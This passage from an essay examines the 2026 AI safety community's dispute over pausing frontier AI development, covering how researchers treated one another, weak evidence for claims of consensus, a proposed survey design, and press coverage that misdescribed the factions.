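The quarrel may still have affected how people treat one another. Pace wrote of his "deep distaste" for Alexander's position, and other critics thought it morally wrong. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour had used similarly moral language in October 2023, when they said supporters of responsible scaling were lying. Vitalik blames a broader change in the San Francisco Bay Area, where he thinks people who worry about AI have moved from building large coalitions to trusting small ones. That could explain why some researchers would rather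 help a careful company win than seek a public agreement. The July letter is a counterexample, because in it staff from rival companies jointly called for an international effort.

### Counting opinions

Alexander claimed that rationalists and effective altruists, the communities to which many safety researchers belong, had reached a consensus in favour of SURA. The public argument is poor evidence of such a consensus. Irving's defence of limited unilateral pauses had 438 points on LessWrong and Grace's list had 398, but readers choose whether to vote, and many of them do not work on AI safety.

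At least 1,386 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but the signatures don't show how many others read it and refused. Many signatories build models and do not work on safety. The total also doesn't measure support for pausing, because the signatories include both Leo Gao, who wants companies to slow the race, and Amodei, who rejects a general pause.

A useful survey would take a random sample of safety researchers and include separate questions about a global pause now, a pause by one company, and a pause only after a test shows danger. A single question such as "Do you support slowing down?" would be too broad, because both Amodei and Yudkowsky would answer yes. Respondents would also report where they work and what they thought in 2023, since people who have left the field or changed employers might otherwise make the camps look more stable than they are.

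### Maps in the press

Journalists have had trouble with the same distinctions. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories of the July letter had urged the American government to slow AI down, when they had only asked for help in developing the means to do so. Some signatories' personal comments show that they wanted an immediate slowdown, but the shared text did not include that demand.

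Axios, quoted by Mok, reported on 12 September that Musk "had pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. This overlooks the pause letter, whose most famous signatory was Musk. His support for Amodei was therefore closer to a return to his earlier position than a change of mind. Mok thought the executives' posts almost seemed coordinated, and warned readers to consider their financial and political interests.

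Four days after those posts, the Associated Press' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported disagreement over a coordinated slowdown. Both stories can be true because three executives can welcome a rival's essay while they and the rest of the industry disagree about what should happen next.

In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions for the American broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026) rejected the idea of two opposing sides and described a range of competing voices and ideologies, which is closer to the evidence. The people pictured with the guide include Timnit Gebru, who rejected the pause letter's premise, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who opposes Amodei's plan, and Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, who both signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Because such a guide covers the whole public argument about AI, Amodei and Yudkowsky can both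 appear as people worried about safety, although Amodei runs a company that trains frontier models and Yudkowsky wants to ban them.
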